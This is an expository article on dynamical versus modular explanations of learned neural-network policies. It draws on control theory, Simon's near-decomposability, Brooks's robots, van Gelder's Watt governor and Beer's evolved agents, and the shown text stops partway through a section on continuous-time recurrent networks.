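# Dynamical and modular explanations of learned policies

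## Policies, feedback loops, attractors and modules

In reinforcement learning and control theory, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions from its observations. A learned policy is usually a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the others. Because no programmer wrote the rule, anyone who wants to know how the network produces its behaviour has to work it out after training.

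An interpreter can explain a learned policy in two broad ways. One is to treat the network and its surroundings as a dynamical system, whose state changes over time by a fixed law, and explain behaviour by the paths that the state follows. The other is to treat the network as a kind of program, made of parts that have separate jobs and pass results to one another. Cognitive scientists were arguing over these two styles of explanation long before large trained networks existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that argument.

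### The closed loop

The simplest policies have no memory, so the current observation alone fixes the action. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, treat the case where the agent observes the whole state s of its environment. If π is the policy and T is the rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next, then

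s(t+1) = T(s(t), π(s(t))).

Once training has fixed the policy π, the current state determines the next one, so applying the same update repeatedly gives the whole future trajectory. This matters for safety because a policy can earn a good average reward and still have a "trap", a place other than the goal where some trajectories end up and stay. The way to find a trap is to study where the repeated updates lead.

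Many policies do have a memory. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one time step to the next, and the same observation can then lead to different actions on different occasions. Three equations describe the loop:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t))
h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))
a(t) = π(h(t), o(t))

Here a is the action, f is the rule that updates the memory, and o is the observation, which depends on s. Substituting the third line into the first leaves a single system whose state is the pair (s, h). Nothing outside the pair drives it, and mathematicians call such a system autonomous. (If the environment or the policy involves chance, the equations give probabilities for the next state instead of one definite state.)

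The middle equation by itself describes a different kind of system, one driven by outside input. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) writes a trained recurrent network in nearly this form and notes that the input makes the system nonautonomous, because each new input applies a different map to the hidden state. In a deployed policy, those inputs depend on what the policy did earlier. An interpreter who replays recorded observations into the network learns how it responds to that recording, but not how it would behave if a different action had led to a different observation. Randall Beer, in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995), concluded more generally that agent and environment are two coupled dynamical systems that jointly produce the agent's behavior.

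A thermostat is a simple example of a policy that produces a cycle only in combination with its environment. Suppose it switches the heater on when the room falls to 19 degrees and off when the room reaches 21. Between those temperatures it leaves the heater as it was, so it has one bit of memory. Suppose also that it is 10 degrees outdoors and that the heater can hold the room 20 degrees warmer than that. The room would settle at 30 degrees if the heater stayed on and at 10 if it stayed off. With the thermostat controlling the heater, the temperature cycles between 19 and 21 for as long as the outdoor temperature stays the same. If the room closes about 63 per cent of the gap to its resting temperature in five hours, the heater is on for about an hour and then off for about an hour. This timing depends on both the thermostat and the room, so an engineer could not work it out from either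 alone.

### One unit and its resting points

A network with a single unit is enough to introduce the rest of the dynamical vocabulary. Let its hidden state be one number that follows

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o(t)),

where tanh is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The state space, the set of all states that the system can be in, is here just that stretch of line. A network of a hundred units has a space with a hundred axes.

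When the input is held at zero, the unit has three resting points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. They are the solutions of h = tanh(2h): 0 and about ±0.958. A resting point is stable if a small disturbance shrinks over time. One step multiplies a small disturbance by the slope of the update, which at a resting point h* equals 2(1 − h*²). At 0 the slope is 2, so the disturbance doubles and the state moves away from 0. At ±0.958 the slope is about 0.17, so one step removes about five-sixths of the disturbance. These two points are attractors, meaning that nearby trajectories return to them after a small disturbance. Any start above 0 ends at the upper attractor and any start below 0 at the lower one, so the unit retains one bit about its past.

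An attractor can be a repeating cycle instead of a single point. With a weight of −2 instead of 2, the unit ends up alternating between 0.958 and −0.958 from any start except exactly 0. A closed, repeating orbit that nearby trajectories approach is called a limit cycle. The thermostat and its room also have a limit cycle, in the space whose axes are temperature and the state of the heater.

With the weight back at 2 and the input held at a negative value, making the input more negative moves the upper attractor and the unstable point towards each other. They meet and disappear at an input of about −0.533, and below that only the lower attractor is left. A change in the number or kind of attractors is called a bifurcation. This one is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable point merge.

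*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) examines a trained network with two sensory inputs and a context signal that selects which input should determine the output. With the second context selected and the first input fixed at 0.036, it tracks the network's resting points as the second input varies from −0.15 to 0.15. A cascade of saddle-node bifurcations rearranges these points so that the network always moves toward the one whose output has the correct sign. Varying the first input, which is irrelevant in that context, hardly changes the arrangement. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) describes how adjusting the recurrent weights during training reshapes the state space and may cause bifurcations that create the attractors required for the task.

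All of this relies on a simplification, the quasistatic approximation: hold a changing input fixed, find the attractors that it would produce, then let it change again. The approximation is good when the state settles much faster than the input moves. When it does not, the attractors can mislead. Start the one-unit network at 0.958, switch the input to −0.6 and keep it there. The only attractor is now at about −0.988, so the quasistatic forecast is a strongly negative state. In fact the unit is still at 0.67 after six steps and drops below zero only at the twelfth, because it has to creep past the place where the upper attractor used to be. (A pulse of the same size that ended after ten steps would leave no lasting trace.)

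Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), applied the approximation to a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. He froze the object at each position in the agent's field of view and calculated where the 14-neuron network would settle. He noted that this is rigorous when the network's dynamics are much faster than its sensory input, and that his own agent doesn't meet this condition. Its state lags behind the attractor, which moves again before the state reaches it. Agmon (2014), in *Action Switching in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, describes such a system as chasing a moving equilibrium point. A map of attractors therefore shows where a policy is heading at each moment, but finding out where it goes requires following the trajectory.

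### What people mean by a module

Modular explanations rely on the word "module", which has at least three meanings. A structural module is a group of units more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the network, and researchers find it by examining the weights. A functional module is a part that does one identifiable job and can be altered with little effect on the other jobs. Finding one requires an intervention, such as changing or deleting a part and observing the effect on behaviour. A module can also be a step in an algorithm, such as "compare the two distances". Such a step is part of a description of the computation, which may not specify which units carry it out.

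None of these can safely be inferred from another. For example, averaging the outputs of a trained network and its copy produces a larger network whose wiring has two completely separate clusters. Neither cluster has a distinct function or performs a single step of the procedure, because each runs the whole procedure.

The reverse failure is more interesting. Consider two memories that fade independently, A losing 10 per cent of its value at each step and B losing 90 per cent. Now build them from two units whose values are x = A + B and y = A − B. A little algebra gives

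x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.4y(t)
y(t+1) = 0.4x(t) + 0.5y(t)

The units form one tight cluster on the diagram, and deleting either one damages both memories. Yet the two memories never affect each other, and changing the sum of x and y while keeping their difference fixed alters only A. The two functions are separate, but they lie along directions in state space that don't match any individual unit.

Beer's agent is a less clear-cut example, and nobody designed its network. Its five interneurons, the units between the sensors and the motors, all connect to one another. When Beer removed the interneuron numbered 10, the agent's score at catching circles fell from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent, while its score at avoiding diamonds went from 99.38 to 99.18. The removal mainly affected one task, even though no boundary in the architecture separates that neuron from the others. The effect was small, and Beer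 left the neuron out of the rest of his analysis, so calling it the circle module would overstate the evidence. The result does show that an interpreter can learn little about each neuron's role from an all-to-all wiring plan.

Steps in an algorithm are the least closely tied to distinct parts of a network. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so the first and third steps of a procedure can occupy the same units at different moments, much as a processor's one adder serves every addition in a program. Damaging those units would then disrupt both steps. A part can also have a clear function without corresponding to any step. A computer's cooling fan appears in no program, and a unit that only keeps the activity of others within range would be similar. Agmon also asks whether particular regions of state space become responsible for particular actions, which he calls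 modularity too, although the same neurons could take part in every region.

### Near-decomposability

Modularity also comes in degrees. The standard way to express this comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. Simon argued that each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

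His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. In a matrix of the heat flow rates between cubicles, with cubicles of the same room next to each other, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough. For a policy, the equivalent would be to replace a few hundred hidden units with a handful of summary variables and lose almost nothing.

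Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems, but held that they are common in nature. He illustrated why with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. One works in stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred per part added, the second watchmaker needs about four thousand times as long per watch. On this view, evolution favours systems it can assemble from stable pieces. The argument transfers poorly to networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at a time instead of adding parts one by one. Whether trained networks are nearly decomposable is an empirical question, and a later section reviews the measurements.

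A second difficulty is the meaning of "weak". Simon's result is about systems described by a matrix of fixed coefficients, and *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on the paper, objects that nonlinearity makes it doubtful whether one can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems at all. We can test this objection on two copies of the one-unit network, where each adds c times the other's state to its own input. With c = 0.1, the extra input can never exceed 0.1, well short of the 0.533 needed to remove an attractor, so each unit keeps its own bit and the pair has four attractors. With c = 0.7, only two attractors remain, one with both units high and one with both low, so neither unit can hold a value independently.

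So far, weak coupling has kept the parts separate, as in Simon's picture, but small weights do this only when the parts are some distance from a bifurcation. If a steady input of −0.53 already acts on one of the units, that unit is so close to the bifurcation that a cross-weight of 0.01 is enough for a low neighbour to abolish its upper attractor. Jaeger's *Modulated Modules* addresses the same problem in robot design, where input from the sensors and from other behaviours can disrupt the dynamics that an engineer has built into one behaviour. Jaeger added a compensating term to the equations to give a subsystem some protection from such input, but training doesn't add a term like this unless someone designs it to.

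### What the dispute is about

Under Beer's definition, a trained network can be both a dynamical system and a computer, so the debate is not about which one it is. Beer defines a dynamical system as a set of times, a set of states and a rule that carries an earlier state to a later one. The states may be numbers or symbols. The definition therefore covers finite-state machines, which have a limited list of states and a table of what follows each input, and Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Because the definition is so broad, showing that a policy is a dynamical system reveals almost nothing about it.

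The remaining disagreement is over descriptions. The thermostat can be fully described as a finite-state machine with two states, heater on and heater off, and a rule for switching at 19 and 21 degrees. This description correctly predicts how the thermostat will respond to any sequence of temperatures. If the outdoor temperature falls from 10 degrees to 0, the heater can warm the room only to 20. The room never reaches 21, so the heater stays on and the temperature holds constant instead of cycling. The finite-state description is the same as before, so someone who had nothing else would not predict this change. A record of the temperature going up and down would not be enough to work out which number to alter to fix it.

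For a given network, environment and range of situations, the question is which description, dynamical or modular, lets an interpreter predict what the learned policy will do in untried situations and after untried changes to its weights or hidden state. The answer may differ between policies, and between questions about one policy. Both descriptions may also hold, with one being much shorter.

The dispute over representation reduces less easily to prediction. Modular explanations usually assign content to the messages between parts, so that one unit carries the distance to the wall and another carries the remembered goal. This treats the messages as representations, which are internal states that stand for something else and that the system uses as standing for it. In the talk abstract *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer asks when we should say that an internal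 state represents something, and how informational and dynamical accounts of the same system relate.

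## The case against explaining cognition by symbols and modules

The modular style of explanation owes a lot to a theory of human thought. In its classical version, thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules. A symbol is an internal token that designates something, and the rules depend only on the token's form. For example, a rule can produce DOCK from the tokens IF BATTERY-LOW THEN DOCK and BATTERY-LOW without any access to batteries. The theory is attractive because a physical mechanism can respond only to physical form, yet well-chosen rules let it produce results that make sense given what the tokens mean. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon stated the theory in its strongest form in 1976, when they claimed that a physical symbol system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

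Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) proposed that perception and language depend on mental modules, and it listed nine marks of a module. A module handles a single kind of subject matter, such as faces or sentences. It runs automatically and fast. Other processes can use its output, which is fairly simple, but not its intermediate results. It has its own fixed neural circuitry, fails in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. The mark Fodor cared about most was informational encapsulation, meaning that a module cannot draw on what the person knows elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them.

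This is a much stricter idea than a functional module. Fodor would not have called two parts of a network modules if they had separate jobs but exchanged information freely. He also did not think that the whole mind was modular. Deciding what to believe or do can depend on anything a person knows, so he took these processes to be unencapsulated.

Robot builders applied the symbolic theory by dividing a robot's control into a sequence of four stages: sensing, modeling, planning and acting. The best-known example is Shakey, which SRI in California built in the late 1960s. Shakey used a camera to update a symbolic description of some rooms and the blocks in them, searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, and then carried it out. The modeling and planning stages work on this description and don't interact with the world directly.

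### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued from the mid-1980s against dividing a robot's control into successive stages that model the world, plan and then act. The robot cannot move until every stage has finished, by which time the room may have changed, and a mistake in the model spoils any plan that relies on it. He also thought that researchers who worked on one stage at a time could assume convenient inputs from the others, so nobody dealt with the hard problems in between.

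Brooks's alternative divides the robot's control system by activity. In the design he published in 1986, the lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things. A second layer makes it wander, and a third picks out distant places and steers the robot toward them. Each layer runs all the time and has its own path from sensors to motors. A higher layer acts by replacing signals inside a lower one. For instance, the wandering layer supplies a heading, and the lowest layer still turns the robot aside if something is in the way. If the upper layers fail, the robot still avoids obstacles. No layer keeps a full model of the room. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, by which he meant that the robot finds out where a wall is by sensing it again.

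Brooks's robots still consisted of parts. Each layer was a set of small finite-state machines, and he could build and debug one layer before adding the next. He objected to a particular choice of parts, a series of stages that each pass a description of the world to the next. Faith's *In Defence of Functional Analysis* adds that separating exploring from avoiding doesn't explain how a robot does either. A layer can work with almost no internal processing only if some sensor responds directly to the thing that matters. The female cricket has such a sensor, since her hearing organs match the male's chirp. A camera doesn't respond directly to an obstacle, because the same obstacle can produce endlessly many images. Even Toto, which Faith calls the most cited robot of Brooks's kind, has localised components that indicate its current situation.

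Brooks answered similar criticism in 1991. He said he had rejected AI's traditional representations and explicit representations of goals, but that a layer could contain a partial model suited to its task. That brings him much closer to his opponents. They still disagree about how much of the world a robot should model and in what form, but the answer probably depends on what information its sensors provide and how fast its surroundings change.

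### Van Gelder's two governors

The philosopher Tim van Gelder went further in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), using an eighteenth-century machine to argue that a system can solve a control problem without representations.

The problem was to keep the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a steady speed while the load and the boiler pressure varied. Van Gelder first imagined a computational solution: a machine that measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, the machine measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates the valve adjustment needed, and makes it. Then it starts again. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, works from an early draft of van Gelder's argument and lists the parts this machine would need: a speed gauge, a pressure gauge,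 two calculators, something to turn the valve, and an executive to keep the operations in order.

James Watt's governor regulates a steam engine's speed with a spindle that the flywheel turns. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

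Wheeler lists five differences van Gelder saw between the two machines. The computational governor passes representations around, divides into sub-agents with separate tasks (which philosophers call homunculi), and repeats a cycle of measuring, computing and acting. Its steps can happen at any speed that is fast enough, whereas the arms of Watt's governor move continuously and in time with the engine. Finally, an algorithm naturally describes the computational governor, while Watt's requires differential equations. Most of these differences depend on the one about representation. Van Gelder defines both homunculi and computation as involving representations, so, as Wheeler notes, a machine without representations has neither. If the arm angle turns out to represent the engine's speed, much of the contrast disappears.

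### The arms and the engine

Van Gelder's main reason for denying that it does comes from the equation for the arms:

θ'' = (nω)² cosθ sinθ − (g/l) sinθ − rθ'

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the vertical, θ' is its velocity and θ'' is its acceleration. The engine turns at ω radians per second, and the gearing multiplies this by n. The arm has length l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction at the hinge. The first term represents the outward effect of rotation on the arm, the second the downward pull of gravity, and the third the friction that resists the arm's motion.

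An arm at rest has no velocity or acceleration, so the first two terms must cancel. Leaving aside an arm that hangs straight down, this gives

cosθ = g/(l n²ω²).

If n = 1 and the arm is 0.25 metres long, the resting angle is about 52 degrees at 8 radians per second and about 67 degrees at 10. Below about 6.3 radians per second, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so no such angle exists and the arms hang straight down. The change at 6.3 is a bifurcation, because above that speed the hanging position is no longer an attractor. Above that speed, anyone who knew the formula could work out the engine's speed from a resting arm's angle.

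The reading fails when the arm is moving. Suppose the engine jumps from 8 to 10 radians per second and stays there. The arm starts at 52 degrees, the resting angle for a speed of 8, accelerates outwards and swings past 67 degrees, the resting angle for 10. Without friction it would swing between 52 and 80 degrees forever, about once every 0.7 seconds, even though 80 degrees is the resting angle for a speed of about 15. Friction makes the swings die away until the arm settles at 67 degrees. The engine's speed is constant throughout, so the speed alone doesn't determine the angle. It determines how the arm accelerates, given the arm's present angle and velocity.

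On a working engine the speed changes too, since the arm is moving the valve all the while. Van Gelder therefore needs a second equation, for the engine's speed, and he leaves it as a sketch. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, fills it in:

Iω' = P₁ − P,

where I is the rotational inertia, P₁ is the torque from the steam and P is the opposing torque from the load. The valve makes P₁ depend on θ.

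The arm equation treats the engine's speed, ω, as a fixed number, and van Gelder introduces this equation by imagining the governor disconnected from the valve. In the engine equation, ω changes. This is the quasistatic approximation, with the engine's speed as the changing input, so the dynamical account already separates the governor from the engine. Van Gelder had also claimed that any division of the governor's operation into steps is arbitrary because the governor works smoothly and continuously. This doesn't follow, because a system with two attractors has two natural regimes even if it passes smoothly between them. The governor may well lack natural steps, but that would be because it always heads for a single resting point, and many systems with equally smooth equations have several.

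Weinberger also corrects the usual account of what the governor does. Van Gelder and many others describe it as holding the engine's speed constant. In fact the speed at rest varies inversely with the square root of the load, and a simple valve shows why. Suppose that the steam torque falls as the arms rise, so that P₁ = k cosθ for some constant k. At rest the two torques balance, so k cosθ = P, and combining this with the resting angle gives

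ω² = gk/(l n²P).

If the load falls by 36 per cent, the engine in the example speeds up from 8 radians per second to 10. This increase is unavoidable with the governor because the same arms respond to the speed and set the valve. The arms have to sit higher to let in less steam, which requires them to turn faster.

The two equations together also yield something that a list of the governor's parts would not. Linearising them around the resting point shows that a small disturbance dies away only if

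r > 2P/(Iω).

Suppose the load would slow the engine by 4 radians per second every second if the steam were shut off. The engine then settles at a speed of 8 radians per second only if the friction constant r is greater than 1 per second. With less friction, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the engine alternately speeds up and slows down. The arms and valve are the same, and do the same jobs, on both sides of this threshold. This supports van Gelder's approach better than anything he says about representation.

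### Whether the arm angle represents the speed

In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel argues that the arm angle does represent the flywheel's speed. His test requires a thing represented, a state that carries information about it, and a user that acts on the state because it carries that information. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle and the valve linkage. The flywheel's speed cannot open or close the valve directly, so the spindle and arms are there to convert it into a form the linkage can use.

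Van Gelder pointed out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they describe the role of a representation without using the word when they say that the arms rise because the engine has sped up, and that the valve closes because the arms have risen. Van Gelder also said that a correlation isn't enough to make one thing represent another. Bechtel agrees, so his test requires a user.

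A stronger point for van Gelder is that the angle and the speed don't correlate except at rest. Bechtel answers that a representation can be late or wrong. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he gives the example of a radiation detector that has only ever produced false alarms. Its alarms still represent leaks because its function is to detect them. By this standard, the arm at 52 degrees just after the jump misrepresents the speed as 8.

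The reply works, but it depends heavily on purpose. Without a purpose, we can't distinguish an arm that often misrepresents the speed from one that doesn't represent it at all. Watt's intentions supply the governor's purpose. Bechtel appeals to natural selection for organisms, and the equivalent for a learned policy would presumably be training. But training selects for the performance of the whole network, and it is often unclear what function, if any, it selected a particular unit to perform.

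Van Gelder's deepest reason was that the arm angle and the engine's speed continuously determine each other, which he thought was too subtle a relationship for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict between mutual determination and representation, and a car's speedometer suggests that he is right. Its needle represents the car's speed even though each affects the other. The speed moves the needle, and drivers slow down when they see the needle climb too high.

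In a 2015 blog post, *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*, a psychologist who had long liked van Gelder's argument conceded that representations may well belong in an explanation of the governor. But she noticed that the patterns of light and sound reaching an animal, which are outside its head, also seem to qualify as representations, and she didn't conclude that cognition needs internal ones.

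Faith makes a related observation about a toy vehicle that steers towards the strongest light. Its mechanism is only a pair of wires that cross from two light sensors to two motors, yet someone could describe the sensors as an input module that sends a representation of the world to an output module. The test for representation may therefore be too easy to pass.

It is also unclear what the arm angle would represent. With the simple valve described earlier, k cosθ = P whenever the engine is at rest, so the angle matches the load as exactly as it matches the speed. Weinberger regards matching the steam supply to the load as the governor's distinctive function. If a thing's function fixes what it represents, the arms arguably represent the load. Bechtel could answer that the arms respond to the load only through the speed. Either way, lifting the arms by hand would partly close the valve, and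 it is hard to think of an experiment on the governor whose result depends on which vocabulary is right.

### How much the governor shows about minds

Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, asks what the governor has to do with cognition. Van Gelder had suggested that cognitive systems may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine. But a Turing machine is a mathematical object, and mathematicians have proved which other formal systems are equivalent to it. The governor is one physical device, and nothing defines the class of systems that are relevantly similar to it, so the suggestion is difficult to test. Eliasmith allows that the governor can serve as an illustration, but he finds nothing new in the lessons that van Gelder draws from it. Neural network researchers already knew, for instance, that very different systems can perform the same task.

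In van Gelder's defence, he never claimed that the governor thinks. One example is enough to show that a task can seem to require computation when it doesn't, but not that cognition works like the governor. Wheeler, who sides with van Gelder, finds the most compelling reasons to think it does in research on autonomous agents acting in their surroundings.

Eliasmith's other complaint, that van Gelder is inconsistent about representation, is harder to answer. Van Gelder recognised that a theory of cognition without representations might seem doomed, so he allowed that attractors, trajectories and even changes in the arrangement of attractors could be representations. Yet he had also said that a device with representations will normally have computation, cyclic operation and homunculi too. It is also hard to see why an attractor could represent something if the angle of the governor's arms can't.

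Isaac, in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, also thinks the debate has given too much weight to intuitions about simple systems like the governor. He recommends analog computers as a better comparison, in particular the MONIAC, which modelled an economy with flowing water. The water level in one of its tanks changes continuously according to physical law and also stands for an amount of money. Such a machine is both dynamical and computational, which makes van Gelder's title question look like a false choice.

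The philosopher Andy Clark's objection concerns tasks quite unlike the governor's. The flywheel is always there, turning the spindle, whereas a person planning next year's holiday has to take account of things that are not there yet and may never be. In 1994 Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry". According to Bechtel, they hold that long-range planning and decision-making need internal stand-ins because the relevant objects and events are absent.

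Van Gelder and his co-editor Robert Port could answer that a dynamical system can store information in its state. The one-unit network with two attractors stores a single bit this way. If a later process acts on that bit, the bit is standing in for something absent. Dynamics can therefore meet Clark's demand, but this answer concedes his point, because the stored state is a representation in exactly the sense that van Gelder said the governor lacked. Bechtel credits the dynamicists more modestly with making researchers ask whether any given behaviour needs a high-level representation.

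### Functions without modules

Faith gives up Fodor's modules but argues that nobody can understand adaptive behaviour without assigning functions to parts. Faith first distinguishes two ways a mechanism can produce regular behaviour. Either some part of the mechanism corresponds to the regularity, or the regularity is a by-product of many processes that have little to do with one another. Faith's example of a by-product, borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, is a shared computer that slows down drastically when more than about 35 people are using it. It slows down because it spends so much time switching between users that it has none left for useful work, not because any component counts them. Someone who believed in a user-counting component would predict the computer's behaviour quite well but be wrong about the mechanism.

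According to Faith, learning and evolution should favour mechanisms with a dedicated part because these generalise better. A lookup table that lists the right response to a pattern at each of a hundred positions in a camera's view is useless when the pattern appears at a new position, because a large share of the pixels have changed. A mechanism with a part that responds to the pattern wherever it appears can handle the new position. Movement can also solve some of this problem. A fruit fly, for example, moves its eye until the image matches a template.

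Faith's evidence includes two robots with evolved neural networks. Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada's robot had to explore an arena and return to a charging area, and the activity of one hidden unit tracked the robot's distance from that area. At the University of Sussex, Inman Harvey, Philip Husbands and Dave Cliff evolved a controller that approached a white triangle and avoided a rectangle. It used two light sensors, one with a field of view above the other's. The robot turned on the spot until only the lower sensor registered white, which happened at the triangle's sloping edge, and then moved straight ahead. The lower sensor excited and the upper sensor inhibited a single unit that switched the robot between turning and moving ahead.

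These examples show that dedicated parts can arise without a designer, but they don't establish Faith's claim that such parts are almost inevitable. For the charging robot, he reports only a correlation between a unit and a distance. To establish that the unit guides the robot home, someone would have to alter the unit's activity and see where the robot went.

On this account, a function is always a role in a particular behaviour. The units that perform it need not be grouped together, just as the members of a political organisation need not live on one street. The same network may also divide into different parts for different behaviours. Faith contrasts this with Fodor's modules, which keep the same role across behaviours. He is wrong, however, to present those modules as Fodor's building blocks for all cognition, since Fodor exempted belief and planning. The looser notion of function seems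 better suited to trained networks, but it means that a part's role in one behaviour is no guide to its role in another.

Faith also doubts that anyone could give a purely dynamical account of an agent in a realistic setting. When a bird lands on a swaying branch, its visual input changes every time a leaf moves, so a complete model would have to include the leaves. In practice, analysts ignore most of the variables and look for a few that matter to the behaviour, which Faith considers functional analysis. The only full analysis he knew of that covered both an agent and its environment used a completely static environment. Beer later analysed an agent catching falling objects, so the environment did change, but the simulated world was too simple to settle Faith's doubt about realistic settings.

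### Whether dynamical models explain or only describe

Philosophers also disagree about what an explanation is. Bechtel describes the usual strategy in biology as mechanistic explanation, which he had analysed earlier with Robert Richardson. Researchers break an overall activity into component operations, then look for evidence that parts of the system perform them. This looks difficult when each part constantly affects the others while they affect it, which Clark calls continuous reciprocal causation. The governor's arms, for example, control the engine while the engine controls them. It may then seem pointless to attribute an operation to any single part.

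Bechtel denies that feedback prevents a system from being analysed into parts. Fermentation has many feedback loops, since some of its reactions consume ATP, the molecule that supplies energy within cells, while others produce it. Biochemists still analysed it into steps, for example by blocking particular enzymes and looking for the substances that built up. The governor is no harder to analyse, because steam pressure, centrifugal force and mechanical linkage are different physical principles that an engineer can study separately.

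This is right, but studying the parts separately does not by itself explain the loop. The condition for a stable engine, r > 2P/(Iω), depends on properties of the engine and its load as well as the hinge. Weinberger adds that some experiments on a feedback loop destroy its function. If someone holds the engine's speed fixed from outside, the steam supply no longer adjusts to the load. An engineer who did this could learn exactly how the valve responds to the arms without learning that the governor keeps the engine's speed steady when the load changes.

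Much of the argument over explanation has been about a model in which the parts hardly appear. People can wag their two index fingers rhythmically in phase, so that the movements mirror each other, or in antiphase, like a pair of windscreen wipers. If they start in antiphase and speed up, at some point their fingers switch to the in-phase pattern. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this in 1985 with an equation for one variable, φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

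φ' = −a sinφ − 2b sin2φ

Both a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster. The angle φ is 0 degrees for in-phase movement and 180 degrees for antiphase movement.

The in-phase pattern is always an attractor. Near antiphase, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 4b − a, so antiphase is an attractor only while b/a is greater than 0.25. An unstable point lies between the two patterns, where cosφ = −a/(4b). When b/a is 0.5, this point is at 120 degrees, so a push of 60 degrees knocks the fingers out of antiphase. When b/a is 0.3, a push of about 34 degrees is enough, and recovery from a small push takes five times as long if a has not changed. When b/a falls to 0.25, the fingers switch to the in-phase pattern. They stay there when the person slows down again, because that pattern is still an attractor. The model also implies that the fingers become more variable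 and slower to recover as the switch approaches, and Kelso and his colleagues later observed both effects.

Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argued in 2008 that this kind of success is sufficient, because a model explains if it accurately describes what happens and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. David Kaplan and Carl Craver objected in 2011 that a model can predict without explaining. They require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components or activities of a mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations. The phase difference is not a component of the nervous system. Haken and his colleagues derived their equation from two coupled oscillators, one for each finger, but they did not identify the oscillators with particular nerves or muscles. For Kaplan and Craver, the equation therefore describes the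 switch but does not explain it.

The standard example of prediction without explanation is a barometer, whose falling needle predicts a storm, though forcing the needle down won't cause one. The finger model does more than predict, because people who deliberately speed up their fingers do cause the switch.

The model is also very general. Two seated people who swing their legs while watching each other show the same shift from antiphase to in-phase movement, although their nervous systems are not connected. Chemero and Silberstein can take this as a sign that the equation describes a real law of coordination. Kaplan and Craver can reply that an equation that fits two such different mechanisms cannot describe either one.

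Carlos Zednik argued in 2011 that both sides were wrong to treat dynamical models as a single type. He classes the finger model as a covering-law explanation, which derives an event from a general law and the starting conditions. Beer's model of his object-catching agent also consists of differential equations, but Zednik counts it as mechanistic because it divides the system into parts and activities. Its variables include the states of individual neurons, so an experimenter can identify the neuron that a term represents and alter it. The finger model predicts what will happen when the fingers speed up, but not what would happen if a surgeon cut a particular nerve. Similarly, a researcher with a covering-law equation for a trained network could predict its behaviour in a new situation without knowing which weight to change.

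## Small simulated agents analysed completely

An engineer designed the steam governor, but nobody designs the details of a simulated agent's controller, so how the controller works is an open question. The analyst also has every equation and can freeze, alter or rerun any part of the simulation, whereas nobody can measure every nerve and muscle behind a wagging finger. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly suggested making up a whole simple creature, such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana, along with an environment for it to cope with.

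Beer applies this idea to what he calls minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that raises questions that interest cognitive scientists. The researcher chooses the agent's body, its surroundings, the network's layout and a way of scoring performance. A genetic algorithm then sets the weights and other parameters, which gradient descent does for most learned policies. The algorithm scores many versions of the network, keeps the better ones, varies them at random and repeats. The score depends only on what the whole agent does, so the researcher doesn't decide in advance whether the network should contain, say, a shape detector.

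### The network equation

The controller is a continuous-time recurrent neural network. Each neuron i has a state sᵢ, which follows

τᵢ sᵢ' = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ' is the rate at which the state changes, and the time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The term −sᵢ pulls the state back towards zero. Acting alone, it would reduce the state by about 63 per cent in a time τᵢ.

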